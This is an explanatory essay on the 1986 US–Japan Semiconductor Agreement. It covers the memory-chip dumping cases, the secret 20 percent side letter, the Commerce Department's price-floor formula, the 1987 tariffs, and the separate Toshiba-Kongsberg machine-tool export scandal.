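# The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement as a Precedent for Chip Policy

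## How the chip dispute led to the 1986 agreement

The United States and Japan signed the five-year Semiconductor Agreement on 2 September 1986. The US Commerce Department set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips sold in America, and the Japanese government promised to encourage Japanese electronics firms to buy more foreign chips. In a secret side letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would hold a little over 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. The US government decided within months that Japan was not complying, and imposed tariffs in 1987. People who argue about chip tariffs, subsidies and export controls aimed at China now look back to the agreement, and their view of it depends a good deal on what they think the original dispute was about.

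### Memory chips and the slump of 1985

The dispute centred on two kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips hold the data a computer is using while it runs. EPROMs keep their contents without power until someone erases and reprograms them. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the economist Douglas Irwin (1996) estimates that DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American semiconductor purchases in 1985, and EPROMs another 3 percent. DRAMs were close to a pure commodity. Buyers could swap one maker's chip for another's, so firms competed mostly on price. Makers also brought out a new generation about every three years, each with four times the capacity of the last, going from 16K (roughly 16,000 bits) in 1976 to 64K in 1979 and 256K in 1982. Once the new chip cost no more per bit than the old one, buyers switched, and a firm still making mainly the old chip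 could lose its sales within months.

DRAM prices fall sharply when demand weakens. A DRAM maker spends most of its money on research and the plant before the first sale, while the materials and labour for each additional chip cost little. In a slump, the firm does better to keep producing than to idle the line as long as the price covers that small extra cost. Its rivals face the same choice, so output stays high and prices fall instead. Learning by doing also discourages production cuts. As a firm gains experience, a larger share of the chips on each silicon wafer work, which lowers its cost per chip. A firm that cuts production in a bad year therefore loses some of the experience that would have lowered its costs the next year.

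American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, and chipmakers expanded capacity expecting that growth to continue, but in 1985 shipments fell by 8 percent. The price of a 64K DRAM dropped from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. The American "merchant" firms, which make chips to sell to others, went from pretax income of over 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent, and cut about 55,000 jobs in nine months. Intel, Motorola, AMD and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and a small Idaho company, Micron, were the only American merchants left in the market, though IBM and AT&T continued to make DRAMs for their own machines.

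Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers. Irwin reports that a federal working group attributed three-quarters of the fall in American companies' revenue that year to lower demand and a quarter to lost market share.

### Why Japanese firms had overtaken American ones

American firms were already weak when the slump began. Their share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from less than 30 percent to 75 percent.

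Much of the shift toward Japanese chipmakers came from their heavier investment. Between 1978 and 1985 they put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, against 16 percent for the Americans. American firms held back after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese newcomers supplied the chips instead, and by 1979 they had 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. They again kept investing during the recession of 1981–82, moved to the 64K chip, and had 70 percent of that market by the end of 1981. They could afford this partly because they were large, diversified electronics companies, often with close ties to a bank that could hold their shares and sit on their boards. Economists have found that firms with such ties cut investment less when cash ran short. The American firms were mostly mid-sized and sold little besides chips.

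Quality also mattered. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative told an industry conference that the company found far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. US producers angrily denied this but later conceded it. The strong dollar of the early 1980s made American exports more expensive, and high interest costs did the same for new plants. American firms were also slow to adopt CMOS, the manufacturing process that the Japanese favoured.

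The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, argued instead that the Japanese government had organised the whole advance. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) did run a joint research programme from 1976 to 1979, with $200 million in funds plus interest-free loans for Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. The SIA estimated total state help for 1976–82, including tax breaks, at between $507 million and $2 billion. Irwin (1996) calls MITI's role "wholly exaggerated" in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*. American public spending on chip research was about ten times Japan's in 1986, though most of it served defence.

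The SIA had a stronger argument about Japan's home market. Until 1975 Japan limited chip imports by quota and all but forbade foreign investment in the industry. If costs fall with experience, a protected home market lets firms gain that experience before they export. After Japan removed these formal barriers, the American share of its market still stayed near 10 percent for the next decade. The SIA blamed informal government pressure to "buy Japan". But Japan's ten largest chip producers were also its largest chip users, accounting for half of consumption, and they traded with one another under long-standing contracts. This arrangement would have kept outsiders' sales low even without government pressure.

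These accounts overlap, but heavy investment best fits the timing of the Japanese gains. The SIA also had a legal reason to stress the Japanese government's role. The trade law it planned to use had so far been used only against government policies, so shrewd investment by private companies gave it no grounds for a complaint. Irwin, for his part, worked in 1986–87 on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, where scepticism about the industry's case was strong.

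### Four cases in six months

The SIA filed the first petition on 14 June 1985, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices that it finds unfair. The petition was based on American firms' share of chip sales, which was 83 percent at home, 55 percent in Europe, 47 percent in other, mainly Asian, markets and 11 percent in Japan. The SIA wanted a comparable position in Japan and an end to dumping, which in US law means selling an import below its home-market price or below an official estimate of its cost plus profit. An earlier draft had also asked for import restraints, but the SIA dropped that demand because IBM, which bought more chips than it sold, wanted low prices.

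For the same reason, the SIA never filed a dumping complaint. Micron, which was not yet a member, filed one on 24 June against imports of 64K DRAMs, naming NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki. On 30 September, Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed a complaint about EPROMs. On 6 December, the Commerce Department opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above, although no company had asked for one. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who proposed it, later wrote that the negotiators needed "shock treatment" to gain leverage.

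The administration was divided. Commerce and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations, sided with the industry. Economists at the budget office, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Justice Department objected that the SIA had identified no current Japanese policy that kept foreign chips out. They also noticed that, by the SIA's own numbers, foreign firms already held nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for their own use.

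The national security agencies gave trade action less support than one might expect. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips, but the National Security Council opposed any trade action against an ally. The Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because a Pentagon faction wanted cheap Japanese components. The trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, made the security case in cabinet-level meetings, opposing the president's own National Security Advisor. GAO's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987) lists national security among the motives for the agreement, but says nobody in government had settled what sort of chip industry security required.

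USTR took up the SIA's petition on 11 July, less than a month after it arrived, for political reasons. The trade deficit was enormous, Congress was threatening a bill that would force the president to impose sanctions, and the White House much preferred a case about opening Japan's market to one about closing America's.

### The dumping findings

In a dumping case, the Commerce Department calculates the margin, which is the gap between the import's American price and a benchmark of fair value. The International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. Commerce found large margins in all three cases.

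| Product | Who brought the case | Commerce finding | Range of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAM | Micron | Final, April 1986 | 11.87–35.34% |
| EPROM | Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor | Preliminary, March 1986 | 21.7–188.0% |
| 256K and larger DRAM | Commerce Department | Preliminary, March 1986 | 19.8–108.72% |

These percentages could show dumping even when a firm charged Americans more than it charged Japanese customers. The ordinary benchmark is the price in the exporter's home market, but Commerce excluded home sales below full cost when they made up more than a tenth of the total. When hardly any other sales remained, it used a "constructed value", its own estimate of cost plus a profit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, noted in its *Posthearing Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (1986) that American users were sometimes importing 64K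 chips from Japan through unofficial dealers because the chips were cheaper there.

The profit element raised the benchmark further. Only one Japanese exporter of 64K chips gave Commerce verifiable profit figures for the first half of 1985, the worst stretch of the slump. That company had earned more than the 8 percent minimum the law prescribed for constructed value, and Commerce assumed the same profit for the other exporters.

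The FTC also thought the cost test itself was unsuited to the industry. In its *Brief by the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (1987), written for a court hearing Oki's appeal, the FTC argued that a competitive firm will normally sell below average total cost when demand disappoints or a newer chip is displacing the old one. The firm has already spent the money on research and plant, so it keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs. In early 1985 the 64K chip faced both conditions. Micron had put the Japanese cost of a 64K chip at $1.25 or more and alleged that the price in Japan fell from $2.30 to $0.90, but by its own account that drop followed a price cut Micron had made in October 1984. The FTC objected that Commerce had applied the 10 percent rule without asking how firms in this industry normally set prices, but it did not claim that the Japanese firms had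 recovered their costs.

The ITC ruled for Micron by four votes to two at the end of May 1986. The majority cited the industry's losses and the fall in prices. One of the dissenters, Anne Brunsdale, pointed out that Japan's share of American DRAM consumption had fallen from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 23.6 percent in 1984 and 13.5 percent in 1985. Over those three years, American and Japanese producers together had earned a gross profit of $165 million on the 64K chip, despite losses in 1985. The FTC added that between 1984 and 1985 shipments of Japanese 64K chips in the United States fell by 29 percent and those of American ones by 21 percent, which would be odd if Japanese producers were trying to drive out their rivals.

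That is good evidence against predatory pricing, but weaker evidence that Japanese competition did no harm. As Irwin notes, DRAMs sold at close to a single world price. Japanese producers could win customers in other countries only by pushing that price down everywhere, so their new capacity would have reduced what American firms could charge even if few of the chips had been shipped to the United States.

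### From deadline to text

Commerce's final rulings on EPROMs and the larger DRAMs were due on 30 July and 1 August 1986, and if the ITC then confirmed injury, duties would follow automatically. Apart from Micron, almost nobody wanted the duties. Computer makers feared that chips would cost more in America than elsewhere. The larger American chipmakers expected Japanese firms to send their cheap chips to Europe and Asia and take American sales there. Japanese exporters preferred any arrangement that raised prices and let them, rather than the US Treasury, keep the extra money.

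Early in the year, MITI offered to set a floor under export prices to the United States. The Americans refused because the offer did not cover exports to other countries. MITI also suggested that Japan's five largest chip users could buy 20 percent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990, but the SIA estimated that this would raise the American share of the whole Japanese market to only about 13 percent. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if the talks failed. In late June Yeutter's deputy told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. The negotiators reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

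The *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), as notified under GATT, the treaty that then governed world trade, opens with market access. Japan "will impress upon" its producers and users of chips the need to take advantage of the opportunities for foreign firms, and the United States will impress on its own chipmakers the need to pursue every sale. Japan is also to set up an organisation to help foreign producers sell and to assess the quality of their chips, and to promote long-term relationships between Japanese buyers and foreign suppliers. The section calls for "gradual and steady" improvement but contains no numbers.

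In a further paragraph of the same part, the two governments declare that they intend to avoid any policy or programme that would cause "inordinate increases" in semiconductor production capacity. The pledge responded to the complaint that subsidised overbuilding had caused the price collapse. But it only states an intention, does not define "inordinate" and includes no monitoring. It also covers only government policies, although private firms had done most of the overbuilding.

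The section on dumping is much firmer about the American market. The United States suspends the EPROM and 256K cases on condition that the Japanese companies sign separate agreements with the Commerce Department. The 64K case had already ended in duties. For other listed products, including microprocessors and other kinds of memory, Japanese exporters report their costs and prices to MITI. If the United States believes that a firm is selling below that firm's own fair value, it can demand immediate consultations, normally limited to 14 days. Japan then "will take appropriate actions" under its laws to prevent such exports. The United States keeps the right to open new dumping cases at any time.

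The agreement's wording is weaker for third-country markets. The governments "recognize the need to prevent dumping" and will encourage their industries to behave accordingly, and Japan "will monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices", but the promise to act is missing. Ronald Reagan nevertheless said on 31 July that the deal would help prevent dumping "in the United States and in third countries" (Reagan Library, 1986). MITI later denied that it had any duty to stop dumping in third countries.

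The agreement's general provisions let either side request consultations as often as it wanted and withdraw on 60 days' notice if emergency talks failed. They contained no penalty for non-compliance. The threat of penalties came from the separate Section 301 case, which the United States had suspended but not closed.

### The side letter

Yeutter had asked MITI's minister for 20 percent outright at a meeting in Tokyo on 28 May. He instead obtained a confidential exchange of letters, which Irwin reprints. In it Japan "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign-owned companies will raise their share of chip sales in Japan to "at least slightly above 20 percent" within five years. Japan "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization". According to the letter, the result depends on competitive factors and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both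 governments.

The secret letter mentions a 20 percent foreign share of Japan's market by July 1991, but it obliges no one to achieve it. It describes the share as an expectation of the American industry, which Japan recognises and considers feasible. Japan promises only to encourage purchases and support foreign firms' sales efforts, and it could do both faithfully without the share changing. A binding commitment would have required Japan to ensure the 20 percent share and allowed the United States to retaliate if foreign firms did not reach it. The price clause is firmer, because in it Japan promises to act to prevent cheap exports. Still, governments do not put a number in a secret letter for no reason, and American officials could fairly say that Japan had accepted 20 percent as a reasonable result.

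The vagueness suited both sides at first. The Reagan administration objected on principle to managed trade, in which governments fix prices, quantities or market shares rather than only setting the rules, and USTR withheld the letter even from other government agencies. The GAO auditors wrote in April 1987 that the administration had a policy of not naming a market share. But the Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan* reported the 20 percent "understanding" within days of the settlement, when American firms held 8.1 percent of the Japanese market. It also quoted George Scalise, who had led the SIA committee involved in the talks, as saying, "There are no guarantees here, just opportunities."

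### How Commerce set the minimum prices

The companies' agreements with the Commerce Department were the part of the bargain with the most immediate effect. Each quarter, Commerce calculated a minimum price for each Japanese exporter's DRAMs and EPROMs sold in the United States, called the fair market value, or FMV (foreign market value in some documents). Setting a separate minimum for each firm was meant to let efficient producers keep undercutting the others.

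An FMV was calculated from cost. The text that GATT circulated sets out the method in an accounting appendix drawn up for the reports to MITI. Manufacturing cost covers wafer fabrication, assembly and testing, adjusted for the share of chips that fail. The firm then adds general expenses such as selling, interest and research, which must be at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost, and a profit of 8 percent on the total. If M is manufacturing cost per chip, the lowest possible floor is M × 1.10 × 1.08, or about 1.19 M.

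The reporting schedule makes it difficult to base price floors on current costs. Under the appendix, firms have up to 60 days after a quarter ends to report their average costs for that quarter. First-quarter costs may therefore arrive near the end of the second quarter, too late to affect any floor before the third quarter's. Suppose a hypothetical firm's manufacturing cost falls by 15 percent a quarter as it gains experience, and Commerce looks only at reported past costs.

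| Quarter | Manufacturing cost | Full cost, with 10% general expenses | Floor if based on current cost | Floor if based on cost two quarters earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.38 | – |
| 2 | $1.70 | $1.87 | $2.02 | – |
| 3 | $1.45 | $1.59 | $1.72 | $2.38 |
| 4 | $1.23 | $1.35 | $1.46 | $2.02 |

In the third quarter the firm may not charge less than $2.38 for a chip whose full cost, including overhead, is $1.59. The formula allows for a profit of 8 percent, but because the cost data are out of date, the minimum price gives the firm 49 percent. If costs fall by a fraction r each quarter and the data are k quarters old, the floor is 1.08/(1 − r)^k times current full cost, so the error is largest for chips whose costs are falling fastest. Exporters also had to report anticipated costs, which could narrow the gap if Commerce trusted the forecasts. Under the appendix, costs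 must also include all the time that production lines stand idle, so the calculated floor tends to rise in a slump, when lines stop and market prices drop.

Commerce issued the first price floors (FMVs) in August 1986, before the formal signing, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Irwin attributes the increase to old production data. GAO auditors heard that Japanese manufacturers had at first refused to supply their costs, which would have left Commerce with little else to use. American computer makers, many of whom had thought the dumping margins were a bargaining tool, warned that they might have to move production abroad. The SIA gave Commerce better figures, and the floors were lower the next quarter.

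## The 1987 tariffs and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The agreement ran into trouble almost as soon as it was signed. The first FMVs, which nearly doubled the American price of a 256K DRAM, did not apply in Asia, where the same chip stayed cheap. Stories soon circulated of traders buying chips there, flying them to Canada or Mexico, and driving them into the United States. By one estimate that Irwin repeats, a car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip could make a single trip worth more than $40,000.

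The gap between chip prices in the United States and elsewhere did damage even without smuggling. American computer makers and chipmakers had both feared it during the talks. To close it, Japan had to get its firms to charge more in every market.

### MITI's limited powers

MITI had no legal authority to make a company cut production. It published forecasts of supply and demand to guide firms' output, and it could delay export licences for firms that ignored this guidance. At first, companies easily got round these measures. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative, although its American parent stood to gain from higher prices.

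In late October the SIA complained to USTR that dumping in third countries was continuing, and proposed retaliation. MITI directed firms to stop, and in February 1987 it recommended that they cut output by 10 percent. The SIA then accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages". Irwin understandably finds this criticism baffling, since Japanese firms could charge more for a commodity chip worldwide only if they sold fewer. Prestowitz, who had proposed the Commerce Department's own dumping case, later conceded that the Americans had in effect asked for "a government-led cartel".

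By early 1987, MITI's controls had stopped sales below the price floors in the United States. Sales in third-country markets and access to the Japanese market remained at issue. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market was 8.5 percent just before the agreement and 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986. Steady growth to 20 percent in five years would have put the share at about 9.7 percent by the end of 1986, roughly one percentage point higher than it was. The share rose to 9.0 percent in the first quarter of 1987, but that figure was published only after the administration had begun preparing to retaliate.

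The European Community also objected to the agreement, complaining to GATT in October 1986 that it raised chip prices for European buyers and gave American firms privileged access to Japan.

### The retaliation

At the end of January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. Even agencies that had opposed the deal now wanted strong measures, because Congress was likely to turn on the administration if another agreement with Japan failed. On 19 March the Senate voted 93–0 for a nonbinding resolution by Pete Wilson, a California Republican. It called on the administration to force compliance but did not explicitly call for retaliation.

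Japanese officials denied that their firms were dumping in third countries. That month the Central Intelligence Agency lured Oki sales agents into selling DRAMs below fair market value in Hong Kong, and USTR officials showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. A few invoices from one company could not establish how common such sales were. The administration's later figures are more useful. By its count, only 59 percent of the DRAM business it was monitoring in third countries initially complied with fair market value. But fair market value was set by a cost formula that tended to run too high when costs were falling.

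Ronald Reagan announced the tariffs on 27 March, citing third-country dumping and the lack of progress in Japan's home market (Reagan Library, 1987). From 17 April the United States charged duties of 100 percent on laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools from Japan. Sales of these goods had been about $300 million, and the duties were meant to keep them out altogether. The administration attributed $135 million of the total to third-country dumping and $165 million to market access. The Commerce Department had at one point suggested $1 billion.

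The tariffs did not cover chips, which American computer makers needed. In a second statement, Reagan said the administration had chosen products to limit the effect on American consumers and businesses, and that other producers could supply all of them (Reagan Library, 1987). Irwin says laptops were an exception because they had few close substitutes. The tariffs still hurt the chipmakers they were aimed at, because NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita also made computers or consumer electronics.

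The legal case was weaker than the penalty might suggest, because Japan's promises on third-country sales and market access were loosely worded. In the formal finding, the Reagan Library's *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1987), Reagan objected that foreign producers did not yet have access "equivalent to that enjoyed by Japanese firms", but the agreement had never promised equivalent access. He did not mention the 20 percent figure, which was still officially secret. However, he did not strictly need a breach, because Section 301 also let him act against foreign government practices that were "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce, as he noted in the tariff proclamation (Reagan, 1987).

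The tariffs shocked Japan. Time's *Trade Face-Off* reported that the dollar fell below 145 yen for the first time since the war, and that the newspaper Asahi Shimbun declared a trade war. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased in private, since the tariffs showed Japanese companies what could happen if they ignored the ministry. Companies did follow its production guidance more closely afterward.

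Reagan lifted the first part of the tariffs on 8 June, at the opening of an economic summit. According to his statement in the Reagan Library (1987), DRAMs accounted for 60 percent of the $135 million, or $81 million, and compliance with fair market value had risen from 59 to 85 percent. That rise covered 26 of the 41 points needed for full compliance, or 63 percent, and 63 percent of $81 million is $51 million, the amount he released. The exact sum suggests that the easing followed a precise test, though Irwin thinks diplomacy also played a part.

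On 4 November Reagan announced that he was suspending the remaining $84 million of the dumping tariffs. He said that third-country dumping had ended for both DRAMs and EPROMs (Reagan Library 1987). He also reported Japan's assurance that there were no restrictions on chip production or shipments, nine months after MITI had recommended a 10 percent cut. The $165 million in tariffs imposed over market access stayed in force until the two governments concluded a new agreement in June 1991.

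### The machine tools

Ten days after the tariffs took effect, another dispute with Japan became front-page news. The toolmaker Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk had violated CoCom's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with equipment for making ship propellers. The electronics company Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of Toshiba Machine's shares.

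CoCom began work in Paris in 1950. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", with no treaty behind it. Its members kept three lists of restricted goods, covering nuclear items, munitions and civilian goods with military uses. A government generally needed every other member's consent to let a company export a restricted item to the Soviet bloc. But each government ran its own licensing office and decided which applications to bring to Paris. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and could not punish anyone. If an exporter misled its own government about what it was selling, the other members might never hear of the sale.

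In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which made the milling machines, and C. Itoh, a large Japanese trading house, handled the export. Kongsberg's trading subsidiary supplied software and the computers that guide the machines. Each machine moves its cutter along several axes at once to shape the curved surface of a propeller blade accurately. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high and able to cut propellers 30 feet across, sold for $17.4 million under a 1981 contract. Four five-axis machines followed under a 1983 contract for $10.7 million. All eight went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

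CoCom barred the export of machine tools with three or more independently controlled axes. For the first sale, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg told their governments that the equipment had only two axes and was going to a civilian plant, and both governments granted licences. MITI alone controlled export licensing in Japan. Its inspectors did not question the application or discover that the machine shipped was not the model on the permit. Wrubel also cites a Japanese press report that a MITI official had written a memo advising Toshiba Machine how to get around the rules.

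### Exposure and punishment

In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom about the sales. Japanese officials claimed that he had first demanded money for his silence. Pentagon officials said that they had uncovered the scheme from other clues. Both accounts could be true, since American officials may have suspected the sales before Kumagai wrote. The companies denied the charge, and Japan reopened its investigation only in the spring of 1987, at American urging. A Detroit newspaper broke the story on 27 April.

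The Japanese and Norwegian governments then moved quickly, as a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) shows. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine on 30 April and arrested two senior employees in late May. Japan barred the company from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and chief executive resigned on 1 July, although the company's own investigation later concluded that the parent had not known of the sales. Norway charged a sales manager and closed Kongsberg's trading company. Norwegian investigators could do little more, because a two-year limit on prosecuting export offences ran out on 4 June.

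In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, roughly $16,000 at the time, and gave the two employees suspended sentences of ten months and a year. The trade ban cost far more, over $100 million according to King's College London.

Japan also amended its law in September 1987, raising the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. According to the National Academies, the amendments gave MITI explicit power to restrict exports for reasons of international security, whereas its established authority had rested on economic grounds.

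### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American officials and politicians thought the damage was enormous. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms said that the distance at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10. King's College London reports that estimates of the cost to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range for anyone to have had a good measurement.

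The claim makes engineering sense. A propeller makes noise when its blades cause sharp pressure changes in the water and when they cut through the uneven wake behind the hull. More accurate blades can reduce that noise. The Soviet navy also had good reason to want quieter propellers, because John Walker, a US Navy man who spied for Moscow for nearly twenty years, had revealed how well the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their sound.

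But the dates do not fit the larger claims. The Soviets had installed two of the nine-axis machines by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were running by late 1984. By mid-1987 American officials believed that the five-axis machines made propellers for submarines and the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. If so, the machines used for submarines had been running for less than three years when the scandal broke. The Victor III class of submarine, which The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* singles out for its much lower noise, entered service in the late 1970s. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of anti-submarine warfare, dates the period of "acoustic parity" from 1980. In June 1985, only months after the five-axis machines started up, The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy* reported that the Soviets were closing the gap.

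Soviet engineers also reduced noise by building engine parts more precisely and covering hulls with material that absorbs sonar. Toshiba Machine may not have been the first Western supplier of such tools. Norwegian police reportedly found that French machines with four or five axes and Kongsberg controls had reached the same shipyard in the mid-1970s.

The sale may still have done harm. A navy can fit new propellers to submarines it already has, so good machine tools could have had an effect sooner than new designs. The Toshiba machines most likely helped the Soviets make quiet propellers in larger numbers, as part of a programme already well under way. Estimates that attribute the whole loss of the American lead to Toshiba are too high.

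### Congress and the 1988 trade act

Ten members of the House of Representatives smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 78–19 against permanently banning Toshiba and Kongsberg sales in the United States, but it adopted Senator Jake Garn's milder amendment to the pending trade bill. Garn wanted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years and bar them from US government contracts. He also wanted talks on making the companies pay for the military damage.

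The administration opposed mandatory penalties. In position papers the Office of Management and Budget circulated in September, the State Department argued that other countries might retaliate, and that Japan and Norway would have less reason to cooperate if Washington punished their companies anyway. It preferred to keep "precise standards vague and discretion maximal", with the threat of severe punishment in reserve. The European Community called the proposed penalties "discriminatory" and "unacceptable", according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, from January 1988.

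IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and other American companies also lobbied against the ban. Apple said Toshiba was its only source of a printer for its desktop publishing system. Toshiba had about 4,000 employees in the United States.

In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988, Congress narrowed the penalties. The act imposed a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, the two firms that had made the sales. It barred their parent companies only from US government contracts, also for three years and with exceptions, so American shops could keep selling Toshiba's consumer goods.

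### Two disputes in the same year

The 1987 tariffs were not a punishment for Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union. The two disputes are easy to confuse because Toshiba was involved in both, as a chipmaker whose other products the tariffs targeted and as the parent of Toshiba Machine.

| Date | Chip agreement | Machine-tool sales |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | United States gives Japan 60 days to comply | American officials raise the sales with Japan and Norway |
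| 27 March 1987 | Reagan announces tariffs | |
| 17 April 1987 | Tariffs take effect | |
| 27 April 1987 | | Detroit newspaper breaks the story |
| 8 June 1987 | Reagan lifts $51 million of the tariffs | |
| 30 June 1987 | | Senate votes for import bans |
| 4 November 1987 | Reagan suspends another $84 million | |
| August 1988 | | Trade act imposes penalties |
| June 1991 | United States agrees to remove the last $165 million | |

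The legal grounds for the tariffs are better evidence than the order of events that the tariffs were separate from the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. American officials knew about the machine tools before they imposed the tariffs, and some accounts mention a Pentagon statement on 19 March, the day of the Senate's 93–0 vote. But Section 301 covers acts of foreign governments that break trade agreements or burden American commerce. Toshiba Machine was a private company that had deceived its own government, and the harm was to American security. The United States could not use its export control laws either, because, as Wrubel points out, they did not reach a Japanese company selling Japanese goods, so Congress had to write a new penalty.

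In his *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade* (1987) on 25 April, two days before the Detroit story, Reagan also told the public that the duties were a response to Japan's failure to enforce the chip agreement. Because chip prices in third countries had risen, he lifted some of the duties in June and more in November, when Congress was angriest with Toshiba. He would probably not have lifted them for that reason if they had been a punishment for the machine tool sales.

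The United States also wanted different things from its ally in the two disputes: higher export prices and more imports for chips, and an end to sales of certain goods to an adversary in the Toshiba case. MITI was the ministry responsible in both and had trouble controlling Japanese companies each time, although it had the power to license machine tool exports and used that power carelessly.

The two disputes came together in Congress. The Toshiba affair came while the administration was under pressure to loosen export controls to help American competitiveness. The Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that a National Academy of Sciences study had encouraged advocates of looser controls that year, and that the Toshiba disclosures then set them back. The trade bill that addressed the Toshiba case also contained proposals to limit the president's freedom under Section 301. In his November statement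 on the chip tariffs, Reagan asked Congress not to force him to retaliate when it would do harm. The State Department made a similar argument about Toshiba. The 1988 act nevertheless made retaliation mandatory for breaches of trade agreements and set penalties of two to five years for foreign companies whose future CoCom violations seriously strengthened the Soviet military. Exceptions to both provisions left the president considerable discretion.

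## What the agreement did, 1987 to 1996

After the 1987 tariffs, Japanese chipmakers largely stopped selling below fair market value in third countries too. They did this by limiting output. DRAM prices normally fall steeply as a chip ages, but American buyers paid more for a 256K chip at the end of 1988 than they had two years earlier, and much of the extra money went to Japanese companies.

### How MITI held back output

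MITI had to work out how much output would produce a target price and then get companies to make no more, whereas an ordinary export quota fixes the quantity directly. It based its quarterly forecasts of supply and demand on surveys of manufacturers and large users. GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a panel that heard Europe's complaint about the agreement, gives Japan's account of the system. MITI expected firms to bring production "almost in line with the forecasts", but it gave no firm a quota, and Japanese antitrust law forbade companies from agreeing on volumes among themselves. Firms had little need for such agreements, because the published forecasts already gave each one a fair idea of what its rivals would make.

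MITI monitored prices through the export licences that Japan used to enforce CoCom's rules. In January 1987 it lowered the threshold at which chip shipments needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and approval took from a couple of weeks to several months. If MITI thought a price was "extremely below costs", it told the exporter. Japan maintained that it never refused a licence because of price, and that exporters who connected the delays with their pricing had misunderstood. Still, exporters whose chips were losing value every month had good reason to avoid the risk of a long delay.

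### Why DRAM prices rose

The price of a 256K DRAM rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes this to another boom in computers and to the production cuts, which by then had also affected investment in new capacity, but does not say how much each contributed.

EPROMs provide a rough comparison. They also had price floors, but their price did not jump. American firms had never left the EPROM market and the Japanese share was much smaller, so Japanese producers had less power to raise the price. So price floors alone do not explain the jump in DRAM prices. But the comparison cannot rule out the computer boom as a cause, since it may have raised demand for DRAMs more than for EPROMs.

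From 1989 MITI intervened less, but American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the FMVs, so the floors were not what held prices up in this period either. The economist Kenneth Flamm saw signs that Japanese producers were by then dividing the market among themselves. Economists call a trade restriction a "facilitating practice" when it helps rivals limit competition without a formal deal. American buyers suspected that Japanese suppliers were taking revenge, but Irwin thinks it more likely that they were serving their oldest customers first, most of whom were Japanese.

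Flamm also argued that pressure from MITI led some companies to delay building new capacity. In *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, Parsons (1999) compared this claim with companies' actual spending. Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, did invest unusually little relative to its output, but NEC did not. The following totals combine Parsons's figures for investment in all kinds of chip by NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu.

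| Year | Combined chip investment, billion yen |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 549 |
| 1985 | 334 |
| 1986 | 160 |
| 1987 | 190 |
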